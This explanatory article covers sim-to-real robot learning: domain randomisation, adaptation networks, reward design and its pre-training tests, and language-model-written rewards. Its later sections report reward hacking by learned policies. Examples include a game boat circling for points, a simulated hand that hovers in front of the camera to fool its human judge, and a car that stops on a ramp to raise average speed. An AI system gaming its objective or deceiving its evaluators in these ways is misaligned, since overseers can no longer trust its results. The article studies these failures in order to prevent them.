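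OpenAI's robot hand made domain randomisation famous. In 2018, its Dactyl system used a policy trained in simulation to turn a block in the fingers of a humanlike hand. In 2019, a similar system solved a Rubik's cube with one hand. For the cube, OpenAI used automatic domain randomisation, which expands the randomisation ranges as the policy becomes more successful. Since then, according to Aljalbout and colleagues, randomised training has helped produce four-legged robots that walk outside the laboratory and drones that race at the level of human champions. Researchers have also tried other ways of choosing the ranges, including fitting them to recorded robot data. DrEureka, a 2024 system, uses a language model to propose them.

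### Letting the policy infer the conditions

The wide range made the cart slow because the policy could not distinguish one floor from another. But if the cart brakes and its wheels lock while it keeps moving, that is evidence that the floor is slippery. A policy with access to the last second or so of observations and actions could use this evidence to adjust its speed.

A common way to train such a policy begins with a teacher. In simulation, the teacher receives the true friction coefficient as an extra input, so it can learn to drive fast on dry floors and slowly on wet ones. Engineers then train a student that receives only the sensor readings and the recent history, and reward it for reproducing the teacher's actions. To do this well, the student has to extract information about the friction from the history. Another version keeps the teacher's policy $\pi$ and trains a second network,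 $\phi$, to supply the missing input:

$$\hat{c}_t = \phi(o_{t-H}, a_{t-H}, \dots, o_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t, \hat{c}_t).$$

Here $\hat{c}_t$ is the estimate of the current conditions, computed from the last $H$ steps.

In *Phys2Real*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) used the second version to push a T-shaped block, and moved a small metal weight to change its centre of mass. They first trained a policy with the block's true centre of mass as an input, then added errors to that input so that the policy would still work with imperfect estimates. They then froze the policy and trained ten networks to estimate the centre of mass from the last ten steps, using differences between the networks' estimates as a sign of uncertainty.

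This is often the case in pushing, because the history contains no useful evidence until the robot touches the block. Wang and colleagues therefore also asked GPT-5, a model that can interpret images, to estimate the centre of mass from photographs. They combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the more certain one:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{c_{\text{image}}/\sigma_{\text{image}}^2 + c_{\text{history}}/\sigma_{\text{history}}^2}{1/\sigma_{\text{image}}^2 + 1/\sigma_{\text{history}}^2}.$$

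For example, if the estimate from the image is 0 centimetres with an uncertainty of 2, and the estimate from the history is 3 centimetres with an uncertainty of 1, the combined estimate is 2.4 centimetres. With the weight at the bottom of the block, this method succeeded in 100% of physical trials, compared with 79% for plain randomisation. With the weight at the top, which was harder, it succeeded in 57%, compared with 23%.

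Iannotta and colleagues made a similar comparison with their box-pushing arm. Each test had 60 attempts, five for each combination of three table surfaces and four boxes. They trained every type of policy three times. The plain randomised policies succeeded in an average of 69% of physical attempts. The best adaptive policies, judged by average return, succeeded in 78%. When the boxes also differed in their centre of mass, the figures fell to 32% and 48%.

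Results seem to depend on what the second network is trained to predict. When Iannotta and colleagues trained it to report the true mass and friction, success rates were 71% and 33%, hardly better than with plain randomisation. The best results came from training it to help predict the box's next position instead. A likely reason is that a heavy box on a smooth table can move much like a light one on a rough table. The network can't distinguish these cases, but it may not have to in order to predict the motion.

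Adaptation also depends on getting the evidence in time. The cart gets little information about the floor until it brakes, and by then it may be too close to the pallet. A teacher that is given information about a wet patch slows down beforehand, but a student can't reliably copy that if its observations don't reveal the patch. Engineers could have the cart test its brakes when it enters the aisle, though this would take a little time.

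### How much to measure, and how much to randomise

Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, studied how many measurements are worth making and how much to randomise afterwards. They used a simulated pendulum instead of a physical robot to represent reality. Its hidden mass and length were 2.0 and 1.5, and the engineer's initial guess was 1.0 for both.

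For each training run, they applied random torques to the hidden pendulum for 0, 5, 10, 25 or 50 rollouts and added noise to its speed readings. They then searched for the mass and length that best predicted the readings, and trained a policy either at those values or across a range extending 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% to either side of them. They ran each of the 25 combinations with ten random seeds, for a total of 250 training runs.

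Measurement improved the return far more than randomisation did. Returns in this task are negative, and values closer to zero are better. Without measurements or randomisation, the average return on the hidden pendulum was −771. Measuring with five rollouts raised it to about −420, ten to −344 and fifty to −337. Once any measurements were available, widening the randomisation band never helped, and the widest band lowered the return by between 165 and 198. Without measurements, randomising both parameters over a very wide range, from 0.3 to 3.0, gave a return of only −749, even though the range included the true values.

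The estimates remained poor. After 50 rollouts, their average distance from the true values was 0.64, compared with 1.12 for the initial guess. The policies still did about as well as any in the study. Perhaps the fit captured how the pendulum responds to torque without recovering the mass and length separately. If so, the accuracy of the predicted motion is a better test of an identification than the accuracy of each parameter.

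Rizvi and Tomar limit the scope of their result. Their simulator used exactly the right equations, and only two numbers, mass and length, were unknown, so measurements could identify them. On a real robot, the main error may be gear play, delay or contact, which no choice of mass and length can reproduce. They expect randomisation to be more useful there. They also found that randomising over a wide band helped when the initial guess was very far off and they had no measurements. The policies trained with wide bands may have needed more than the 75,000 training steps they were given. Because randomisation uses no robot time, the experiment tests how much to randomise after a given amount of measurement, not how to split robot time between the two.

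The policies in this study also had no history from which to infer the pendulum's properties. Iannotta and colleagues tested the effect of such inference on another simulated pendulum, whose gravity, length and mass each varied from 0.1 to 2 times the normal value. A plain randomised policy had an average return of −575, compared with −384 for a policy given the true values and −382 for the best policy that had to infer them. In that experiment, nearly all the loss from plain randomisation came from not knowing the current conditions.

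It therefore makes sense to measure whatever is easy to measure, and to use randomisation and adaptation for the rest. In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) object to doing this from the start of training. They argue that a simulator that closely matches the robot can make it harder for the policy to learn at all. They work at the University of Texas at Austin and at Apptronik, which makes the Apollo humanoid.

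One argument is that realistic joint stiffness slows learning in large, heavy robots. Early in training, the policy tries random target positions for the joints, and a controller applies a torque that increases with the joint's stiffness and its distance from the target. If every dimension of a robot grows by a factor $c$, its mass grows by $c^3$, and the stiffness it needs to hold itself up grows by about $c^4$, but the torque available from its motors grows by only about $c^3$. In a robot twice the size, the same random movement therefore uses twice the share of the available torque. The motors keep hitting their limits, and the policy learns slowly. Engineers can lower the stiffness to help it learn, but then the simulated joints no longer match the real ones.

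Apollo's developers avoided this problem by using two simulators. They first trained a walking policy in Isaac Lab on a simplified robot, with soft joint control and no joint friction, delay or torque limits. At the same time, they trained a network to predict the robot's next pose. They then trained a new policy in a carefully measured model in MuJoCo, rewarding it for following the predicted poses. The new policy ran on the physical Apollo without further training.

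According to Morgenstein and colleagues, connecting the two simulators only through the robot's poses also lets a team try new tools for the first stage. Parameters fitted for one simulator may not work in another, so a team that has put a lot of work into measurements can otherwise become tied to one program.

The case shows that the method can work, but it is weak evidence that the usual method would have failed. The position paper gives no trial counts or success rates, and it doesn't compare the result with a policy trained in the accurate model from the start. The paper also conflicts less with the pendulum study than its title suggests, because Apollo's final policy was still trained in a simulator that engineers had matched closely to the robot. The disagreement is about whether training should start in such a simulator, and the pendulum study can't settle that because a pendulum is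 too easy to control.

### Recent results on physical robots

The largest of these physical tests comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes MolmoBot, a set of policies trained entirely on simulated demonstrations. Scripted planners with full knowledge of each scene produced 1.7 million examples of robots picking up, placing and opening things. The engineers varied the lighting, textures, camera positions, friction and mass. The policies learned to imitate the planners, without reinforcement learning.

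Ai2 tested its main policy on a tabletop robot arm in four real settings at two institutions. The policy picked up an object and put it in the right place in 79.2% of 120 trials. π0.5, a leading policy trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data, succeeded in 39.2% of its 120 trials. This is strong evidence that simulated data alone can be enough for moving rigid objects on a table, although independent replication would make it stronger.

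Doors were much harder. A version of MolmoBot trained only to open doors succeeded in 77.7% of simulated attempts. In nine physical attempts, it grasped the handle four times and opened the door twice. Hardware faults disrupted some of the attempts, so the trials don't show how much of the difference came from the simulator.

Ai2 also tested which kinds of variety help, using 30 physical attempts for each policy. More demonstrations improved the results on the real robot. More types of object improved the simulated scores, but the physical scores soon levelled off. The number of different simulated buildings made little difference to either score. Engineers who add more randomisation should therefore check on hardware that it covers something the task depends on.

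*FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that controls a Unitree G1 humanoid as it walks up to a bowl and picks it up, using cameras on its head and wrist. A separate, previously trained controller handles balance and leg movements. The robot succeeded in 22 of 30 physical trials (73.3%) in rooms it had never seen.

The policy first learned by imitating a scripted controller in about 150,000 simulated scenes. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 5,000 to 50,000 raised the simulated success rate from 40% to 67%, but going to 150,000 did not raise it further. Rayyan and colleagues attribute this plateau to the policy lacking information that the script had. The script kept track of whether the robot was walking, reaching or closing the gripper, while the policy had to infer this from a single moment's camera images and joint positions. The policy often started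 to grasp while the bowl was still out of reach.

Reinforcement learning in the simulator improved the policy. The policy attempted each task eight times from the same starting state, which would be impractical with a physical robot. Training then made the actions from successful attempts more likely. The only reward was 1 for fetching the bowl and 0 for failing. The policy learned to keep walking until the bowl was within reach, and its simulated success rate rose from 67% to 83%. On the physical robot, successes rose from 17 to 22 out of 30. A difference of five could easily be chance, but it agrees with the simulated result.

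Before adding reinforcement learning, Rayyan and colleagues tested two variants of the policy. One used a different pretrained network, SigLIP, to process the camera images. The other commanded absolute joint positions instead of changes from the current position. The variants succeeded in 42% and 45% of the simulated trials, but neither succeeded once in ten physical trials, where those rates would have led to about four successes each. Rayyan and colleagues suggest that SigLIP captures geometry less well. That can't be the whole explanation, since MolmoBot also uses SigLIP and works on a real robot.

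## Writing the reward and testing it before training

The bowl-fetching humanoid could learn from a reward given only for success because it had already learned the basics by imitation. A policy trained from scratch usually needs extra reward terms to guide it, and each one can reward something the engineers did not intend.

### The parts of a robot reward

Many robot rewards combine terms for the task itself, progress towards it, effort and safety. For the warehouse cart, the reward for step $i$ might be

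$$r_i = \underbrace{10\,D_i}_{\text{task}} + \underbrace{(d_i - d_{i+1})}_{\text{progress}} - \underbrace{0.01\,M_i}_{\text{effort}} - \underbrace{5\,C_i}_{\text{safety}}.$$

Here $D_i$ is 1 if the cart docks on that step, $d_i$ is its distance from the dock in metres, $M_i$ is 1 while the motors are on, and $C_i$ is 1 if the cart hits something, which ends the run.

The weights set the trade-offs between outcomes. In this reward, a collision cancels out five metres of progress. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on learned driving and found some strange trade-offs. One reward, from the paper that introduced the CARLA driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre towards the goal and deducts 0.00002 points for total collision damage, so wrecking the car cancels out only a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. A crash still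 lowers the return, because it ends the run before the car can earn the remaining points for progress, but the damage term contributes almost nothing.

Anything the reward leaves out has a weight of zero. If a driving reward has no term for passenger comfort, the policy can brake and accelerate hard without penalty. Terms can also overlap. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both count damage to the car.

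### Paying for success or for progress

A policy receives a *sparse* reward only for finishing the task, and a *dense* reward at nearly every step. Knox and colleagues summarize the standard textbook advice as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". A sparse reward follows this advice closely but gives the policy little to learn from. AWS describes an example for its DeepRacer car, which gets 10 for reaching the finish and −1 for leaving the track. With this reward, the car wanders between start and finish, sometimes backwards, and training can take a long time.

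AWS then suggests rewarding progress, but in its example code the reward at every step is the share of the track completed so far, rather than the gain since the previous step. A car that stopped just before the finish would collect almost the full reward at each step until the run ended, like the cart that waited beside its dock. Slower cars that finish also earn more than faster ones. If the share rises evenly from 0 to 1, a lap of 150 steps earns about 75 points and a lap of 300 steps earns about 150.

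*Potential-based shaping* gives the policy guidance without this problem. The engineer chooses a function $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, that is higher in more promising states, and adds to each step's reward

$$f_i = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i).$$

Over a run of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{T} \gamma^{i-1} f_i = \gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1).$$

If the engineer sets the potential to zero wherever a run can end, only $-\Phi(s_1)$ remains, which depends only on the starting state. All policies that start there receive the same addition, so their ranking doesn't change. Knox and colleagues call this guarantee *policy invariance*. It goes back to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell.

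The cart's half-metre bonus shows the difference. Let the potential be 1 within half a metre of the dock and 0 elsewhere, including at the dock itself. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the cart gains 0.99 on entering the zone and loses 0.01 for each step it stays there. If it stays forever, the losses discounted to the moment of entry total exactly 0.99, which cancels the gain. The bonus for parking beside the dock is now worth 0 instead of 100, and a cart that docks still gets its 10 points.

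Without the discount factor in the formula, the reward would be the plain change in potential, and a cart that entered the zone and left again would gain 1 and then lose 0.99 after discounting, for a net gain of 0.01. The progress term in the cart's reward above has this small flaw when training discounts later rewards.

Policy invariance means that adding a shaping reward does not change which policy is best. It does not guarantee that training will find that policy faster, and it cannot repair a faulty task reward. Invariance can fail if a time limit ends the run in a state with a non-zero potential.

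Driving researchers have made little use of this guarantee. Of the 19 publications in Knox and colleagues' review, 13 clearly included shaping, such as rewarding the car for staying near the lane centre or penalising lane changes. The reviewers examined eight of these closely, and none separated the shaping from the task reward or discussed a guarantee. Shaping can easily discourage good driving. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes also applies when the car moves away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

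### A DeepRacer reward that favours slow laps

AWS's centre-line reward for DeepRacer gives 1 point per step if the car is within a tenth of the track's width from the centre line, 0.5 within a quarter, 0.1 within a half and 0.001 beyond that. It has no term for speed.

Suppose the simulator scores the car 15 times a second, giving it one point each time it is on the line. The original system took about ten actions a second, but the rate doesn't affect the comparison. A car that stays on the line and finishes in 20 seconds earns $20 \times 15 = 300$ points, while one that finishes in 10 seconds earns 150. If there is no discounting and the run ends at the finish, the highest-scoring policy is to drive as slowly as possible.

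Discounting narrows the gap, but the slow lap still earns more. AWS recommends discount factors of 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999. At 0.99, the slow lap earns 95 points and the fast one 78, because each extra step still adds some reward. If the run lasted for a fixed time instead of ending at the finish, the two cars would earn the same, so there would still be no incentive to go faster. Yet AWS compares trained policies by their average time over three consecutive laps.

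Rewarding the *gain* in progress fixes this. If a full lap is worth 100 points, spread evenly over its steps, then at a discount factor of 0.99 the discounted total is 52 for the ten-second lap and 32 for the twenty-second lap.

AWS also offers a version of the centre-line reward to prevent zig-zag driving. It multiplies the step's reward by 0.8 whenever the steering angle exceeds 15 degrees. AWS expects the policy to learn to drive smoothly in simulation and says it will probably do the same on the physical car.

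That smoothness comes with less freedom to steer, because the penalty applies to a necessary turn in a sharp bend as well as to a pointless wiggle. A car that has drifted into the 0.5 band earns 0.5 for a step of gentle steering but only 0.4 for a step of steering sharply back to the line, so correcting the drift sharply lowers the immediate reward. Swings of less than 15 degrees are not penalised. Weaving can even earn more than driving smoothly, because penalised steps still earn points. A car that steers sharply at every step but stays near the line for 200 steps earns 160, more than the 150 for a smooth lap in 150 steps.

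### Scoring hand-made runs

None of these calculations needed a trained policy. Knox and colleagues propose a similar check for any reward. Take two runs, $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$, where people clearly agree on which is better, and see whether the returns agree:

$$\tau_A \prec \tau_B \iff G(\tau_A) < G(\tau_B).$$

The symbol $\prec$ means "is worse than", and $G$ is the undiscounted return. One clear pair ranked in the wrong order shows that the reward is flawed.

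An engineer can test the reward before training with a handful of recorded runs, made by steering the simulated cart by hand or with a short script. The runs should include a good one, a slow but careful one, one in which the cart does nothing, and a few bad ones. Somebody who knows the job, and preferably didn't write the reward, ranks them before seeing any scores. The engineer then applies the actual reward code to the recordings, sorts the runs by return, and examines every pair whose order differs from that person's ranking.

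The table does this for the four-part cart reward. Each run starts 20 metres from the dock, and the cart takes ten steps a second.

| Rank by intention | Run | Return | Rank by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps clear of people and docks in 30 s | 10 + 20 − 3 = 27 | 2 |
| 2 | Waits for a worker to cross and docks in 60 s | 10 + 20 − 6 = 24 | 3 |
| 3 | Stays parked with its motors off | 0 | 5 |
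| 4 | Passes a worker at full speed with 10 cm to spare and docks in 25 s | 10 + 20 − 2.5 = 27.5 | 1 |
| 5 | Drives 15 m towards the dock and hits a rack after 20 s | 15 − 2 − 5 = 8 | 4 |

Four of the ten pairs are in the wrong order. The near miss ranks first because the reward has no term for distance from people. The collision scores higher than staying parked because the cart earns more for its progress than it loses by crashing. The collision penalty would have to exceed 13 to correct that.

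*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this kind of comparison into a metric for how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences. It warns that the metric can mislead designers if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe. If two warehouse managers disagree about whether a near miss is worse than a parked cart, they should settle that before anyone adjusts the weights.

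The runs should cover ordinary scenes as well as difficult ones. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) tested a method that picks the driving scenes most useful for correcting a reward. With simulated designers, the method worked better than picking scenes at random or using a simple rule to pick difficult ones. In one example, the faulty reward made the car crash on a road with only two other vehicles.

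### How many crashes does the reward allow?

Real policies risk a crash rather than choosing a certain one, so the order of the runs is not enough. Knox and colleagues therefore also calculate an *indifference point*, the success rate $p$ at which attempting the trip and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$G(\tau_{\text{idle}}) = p\,G(\tau_{\text{success}}) + (1-p)\,G(\tau_{\text{crash}}).$$

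Suppose a driving reward pays 1 point per kilometre, deducts 100 per crash, and gives a parked car nothing. A car that averages $K$ kilometres between crashes earns

$$1 - \frac{100}{K}$$

points per kilometre. This is positive whenever $K$ is above 100, so any car that crashes less than once in 100 kilometres does better than staying parked. If the designers want at least 100,000 kilometres between crashes, the penalty has to be 100,000 points.

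The cart's reward still fails this test after the correction from the table. With a collision penalty of 14, the crashed run scores −1, below the parked cart's 0. But a successful trip scores 27, so driving has a higher average score than staying parked even with 26 crashes for every success. For parking to score higher whenever more than one trip in 10,000 ends in a crash, the penalty would have to be about 270,000.

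Knox and colleagues could apply the tests to nine published driving rewards. Seven of them gave a higher return to a trip that ended in a crash halfway than to staying parked, although one of the seven was for a racing game. The other two had the right order but very lax indifference points. One, for crossing junctions, deducts 0.01 points every fifth of a second and 10 for a collision, and pays 1 for getting across. A four-second crossing scores 0.8, a crash halfway −10.1, and waiting out the 20-second limit −1. The indifference point is

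$$p = \frac{-1 - (-10.1)}{0.8 - (-10.1)} \approx 0.835,$$

or about five successful crossings per crash.

The most cautious of the nine rewards favours driving over not driving as long as the car covers about one kilometre per crash. By the paper's rough estimate, that is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. The calculations depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, but reasonable changes to these would hardly matter with a gap this large. A policy trained on such a reward may still drive much more safely than the reward requires, because a crash usually forfeits any reward the car could have earned on the rest of the trip.

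Large collision penalties can teach a policy early in training not to move at all, because its first attempts nearly always end in a crash. This is a common argument for small penalties. Knox and colleagues accept that it can happen, but suggest starting from a policy that can already drive reasonably well, or raising the collision weight gradually during training until it reaches its proper value. Either way, the penalty in the final reward should reflect the risk people are willing to accept.

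### What practitioners do

Most practitioners adjust the reward by trial and error. They train a policy, watch it, change the reward and train again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% of whom said they had designed their latest reward this way.

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, mostly graduate students, design a reward for a simple game. The character moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. The aim is to keep the character from being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

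A reward counted as correct if the best policy under it was also the best at the game. Of the 30 final rewards, 25 were correct when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were still correct when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of participants submitted a reward that failed in at least one layout of a very simple game.

Participants went wrong mainly because they judged each situation separately and forgot that rewards add up. One of them gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, earning 0.3 a step and never eating, even though the ranking of situations is sensible enough. Overall, 83% of participants ranked situations like this, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. Scoring one whole run of drinking and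 one of eating would have exposed the mistake.

Shaping was unnecessary because every available algorithm could learn from a reward of 1 whenever the agent was not hungry, but 97% of participants shaped their rewards.

The study also found that people fit their rewards too closely to one learning setup. The researchers retested the participants' rewards with three standard algorithms. Twenty-two participants had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had discarded a reward that, with at least one algorithm, did much better than the one they submitted. In a separate experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well the resulting policies played. Changing only the discount factor produced almost unrelated rankings, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 (1 would mean the same order). A team that changes its algorithm or discount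 factor should therefore not assume its old reward still works well.

The study used one toy problem and one-hour sessions, so its percentages may not apply to professional robot teams. Those teams have more time, but they must choose far more than four numbers and often have no exact measure of success to check them against.

Booth and colleagues see the layout failures as support for an idea from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). A designer writes a reward with certain training scenes in mind, so the reward is only evidence of what the designer wants, and it is less reliable in other scenes. The 2017 paper's method infers which objectives could have led to that reward in those scenes, and plans cautiously wherever those objectives conflict. A cart using it might avoid a type of floor that its designers had never considered, instead of driving over it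 because the reward includes no penalty for it.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can automate the trial and error. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code without its reward. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions, and Eureka trained a policy on each one that ran, then chose the best using a separate measure, such as the success rate. Eureka gave GPT-4 a record of how that measure and each reward term had changed during training, and GPT-4 wrote 16 revised versions. Each search had five such rounds, for up to 80 training runs, and the researchers ran five searches per task.

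They tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, and report that its rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of the tasks. That figure seems to include ties, since Eureka is listed as equal or better on 24 of the 29 tasks in the detailed results. The result is still impressive, especially because they used training settings tuned for the human rewards. But the search can only be as good as the measure used to choose the best reward.

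That becomes a problem when the policy has to run on a physical robot. A simulated robot can often score higher by overworking its motors or moving unnaturally, so the search tends to discard rewards that penalise such behaviour. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) added a safety instruction to the prompt so that the language model would include terms for stability, smoothness and other desirable features of the task. They preferred this to adding penalties afterwards, because a penalty that is too large relative to the rest of the reward can make the robot overly cautious.

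DrEureka then tests the resulting policy in simulators with different physics to find the range of each setting in which the policy still works. The language model uses these ranges to choose what to randomise and by how much. On a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, DrEureka's policies walked 34% faster and 20% farther across various terrains than policies trained with a human-designed reward and randomisation. Both the reward and the randomisation differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reward. DrEureka also trained a policy that kept the robot balanced on a yoga ball for minutes.

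Later work has looked more closely at how high-scoring robots behave. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six published methods, including Eureka, on four sets of simulated tasks, and tested 30 individual design choices, of which only four clearly helped. Two of its authors then watched recordings and rated whether the robot had completed the task and whether it had done so naturally.

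Nine of 67 policies trained on simulated humanoids earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed instead of walking or crawling. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch, even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

These failures came from the human-written benchmark rewards as well as the language models. Two simple scripts with no learning earned comparable scores on the humanoid tasks by hopping backwards or rocking in place. Both raters were authors of the paper, but rocking in place is easy to distinguish from walking.

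Watching recordings also has limits. The raters' judgements of task completion correlated well with the benchmark score for simple arm tasks (0.78) but weakly for the care tasks (0.36) and the humanoids (0.26). A video doesn't show how hard a robot is pressing. The scratching robot did score poorly on the benchmark's separate measure of the patient's preferences.

Some requests are also hard to put into code. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, tested several methods of making simulated robots move in particular gaits, using the same language model to write the rewards. Eureka scored well on a four-legged robot's trot, at 79.6% on a measure that combines footfalls, speed, smoothness and staying upright. It scored only 0.8% on a canter, where the measure is mainly the share of strides with the right footfall pattern. Text2Reward, another method, reached 67.8% on the canter,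 so a language model could write a working reward for that gait.

The researchers' own method, ROOT, has a second model watch videos of each trained policy and describe what is wrong. It also keeps every earlier attempt, so the search can return to a promising reward after a bad revision. ROOT scored 86.8% on the trot and 70.5% on the canter, but it was not always the best. On a sideways crawl with a different robot, it scored 47.7%, while Text2Reward scored 65.2%. Video feedback can also miss a lot. A video model gave another method's trot 4.61 out of 5 for matching the request, although that trot scored only 9.8% on the combined measure.

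Engineers can also apply the hand-made-run test to rewards written by a language model. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* covers a method called CARD, which automates a version of this test. CARD stores runs from earlier rounds and, before training a policy on a new reward, checks that the reward ranks the successful runs above the failures. This reduces computing time, but the result depends on which runs are labelled successful. If the benchmark counts the 3-kilonewton scratch as a success, a reward that favours it will pass.

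## How policies exploit errors in the reward and the simulator

The cart that parks beside its dock exploits an error in the reward, while a robot that slides along without pushing against the floor exploits an error in the simulated physics. If a policy's unwanted behaviour would still score well in a simulator with perfect physics, the error is in the reward.

### Four early cases

The boat that circled for points was playing a game called CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the researchers expected the game's score to reflect finishing the race, but players score by hitting targets along the route. The policy found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than human players'. The game's physics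 worked as intended, so the error was in the reward.

Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained with human feedback to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the person judging it into thinking it had grasped the object. This is also an error in the reward, because the simulator moved the hand correctly but the person misjudged the result.

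In 1997, the researcher Feldt used simulated evolution, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best, to find ways of braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts that nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. Some designs produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero. Zero force meant no stress on the aircraft or pilot, and these designs received a perfect score. Rewarding low stress was reasonable, but the simulator calculated the force incorrectly.

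The simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground also relied on faulty physics. Krakovna and colleagues argue that such cases matter outside simulators too, because they result from assumptions that the designers never examined. For example, the designers of a real traffic-routing system might assume that its software has no bugs, but a capable policy could find one.

### When a reward is hackable

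Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. They call the reward used in training the *proxy*, and the reward that captures what people want the *true reward*. Let $J_P(\pi)$ and $J_T(\pi)$ be a policy's expected returns under each. The two rewards are *hackable* if the available policies include some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_P(\pi) < J_P(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi').$$

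Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like an improvement in training but makes the real result worse.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A proxy reward that gives one point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning both other rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers two clean rooms. If the proxy gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, cleaning one room never scores higher than cleaning two. This proxy is unhackable as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

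That protection disappears once the policy can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time. On average, it scores 0.4 points on the proxy and cleans 1.4 rooms. Another policy cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, averaging 0.5 points and 0.5 rooms. The second policy scores higher on the proxy but leaves the house much dirtier.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum,

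$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F_\pi(s,a),$$

where $F_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. Small changes to the policy's probabilities can shift these counts in many directions. Unless the two rewards rank all policies identically, some small shift raises one return and lowers the other. Among all policies that may act at random, a proxy is therefore unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same return. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum does not help, and neither does considering only policies that are nearly free of randomness.

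In practice, almost any robot reward that leaves out something people care about is hackable, however carefully engineers write it. Skalse and colleagues conclude that engineers have to limit either the policies training can reach or the optimisation itself. They recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

They also say their definition is arguably too strict. Under it, a dishwashing reward could count as hackable because it ranks a policy that solves climate change below one that washes more dishes, even though no dishwashing robot will come across the first policy in training. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and it doesn't predict how often training will produce a harmful exploit.

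### What happens as policies become more capable

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained networks of different sizes on each task, the largest having between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. Larger networks tended to earn more of the proxy reward and less of the true reward. The true reward dropped for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it dropped suddenly, when networks above a certain size adopted a different kind of behaviour.

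In one traffic task, the policy controlled a car that had to merge onto a highway. The aim was to keep journeys short, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks merged, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. Some made-up numbers show why this pays. Suppose 20 cars travel at 25 metres a second and have to slow to 23 to let the car in. If it merges, all 21 cars average 23. If it stays on the ramp, the average is

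$$\frac{20 \times 25 + 0}{21} \approx 23.8,$$

but one passenger never arrives.

Pan and colleagues also tested longer training, more precise actions and better observations, each in one task. All three tended to lower the true reward. In most of the cases they examined, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated across runs, even where the policy exploited the proxy. Agreement between the two on ordinary runs is therefore weak evidence that a proxy is safe to optimise.

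Greater capability sometimes helped. In one Riverraid task, where the proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better and scored more points in the game. However, some policies collected the survival reward by exploiting a simulator bug that held the plane at the start of the level while the game continued.

Later experiments confirm that ordinary training finds such flaws. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tested standard learning algorithms on four small grid games with known loopholes and three simulated robot tasks with planted bonuses. The algorithms exploited the flaw in all seven. The paper mainly compares learning methods, so it doesn't test whether a larger network would have found the flaws sooner.

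### Foot jitter in the Open Ant simulator

An exploit of the physics turned up during the development of a four-legged research robot. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, describe the robot, which weighs 1.2 kilograms, has two motors in each leg, and comes with a simulation in MuJoCo. In their reported experiments, the reward at each step is the distance the robot has moved in the desired direction:

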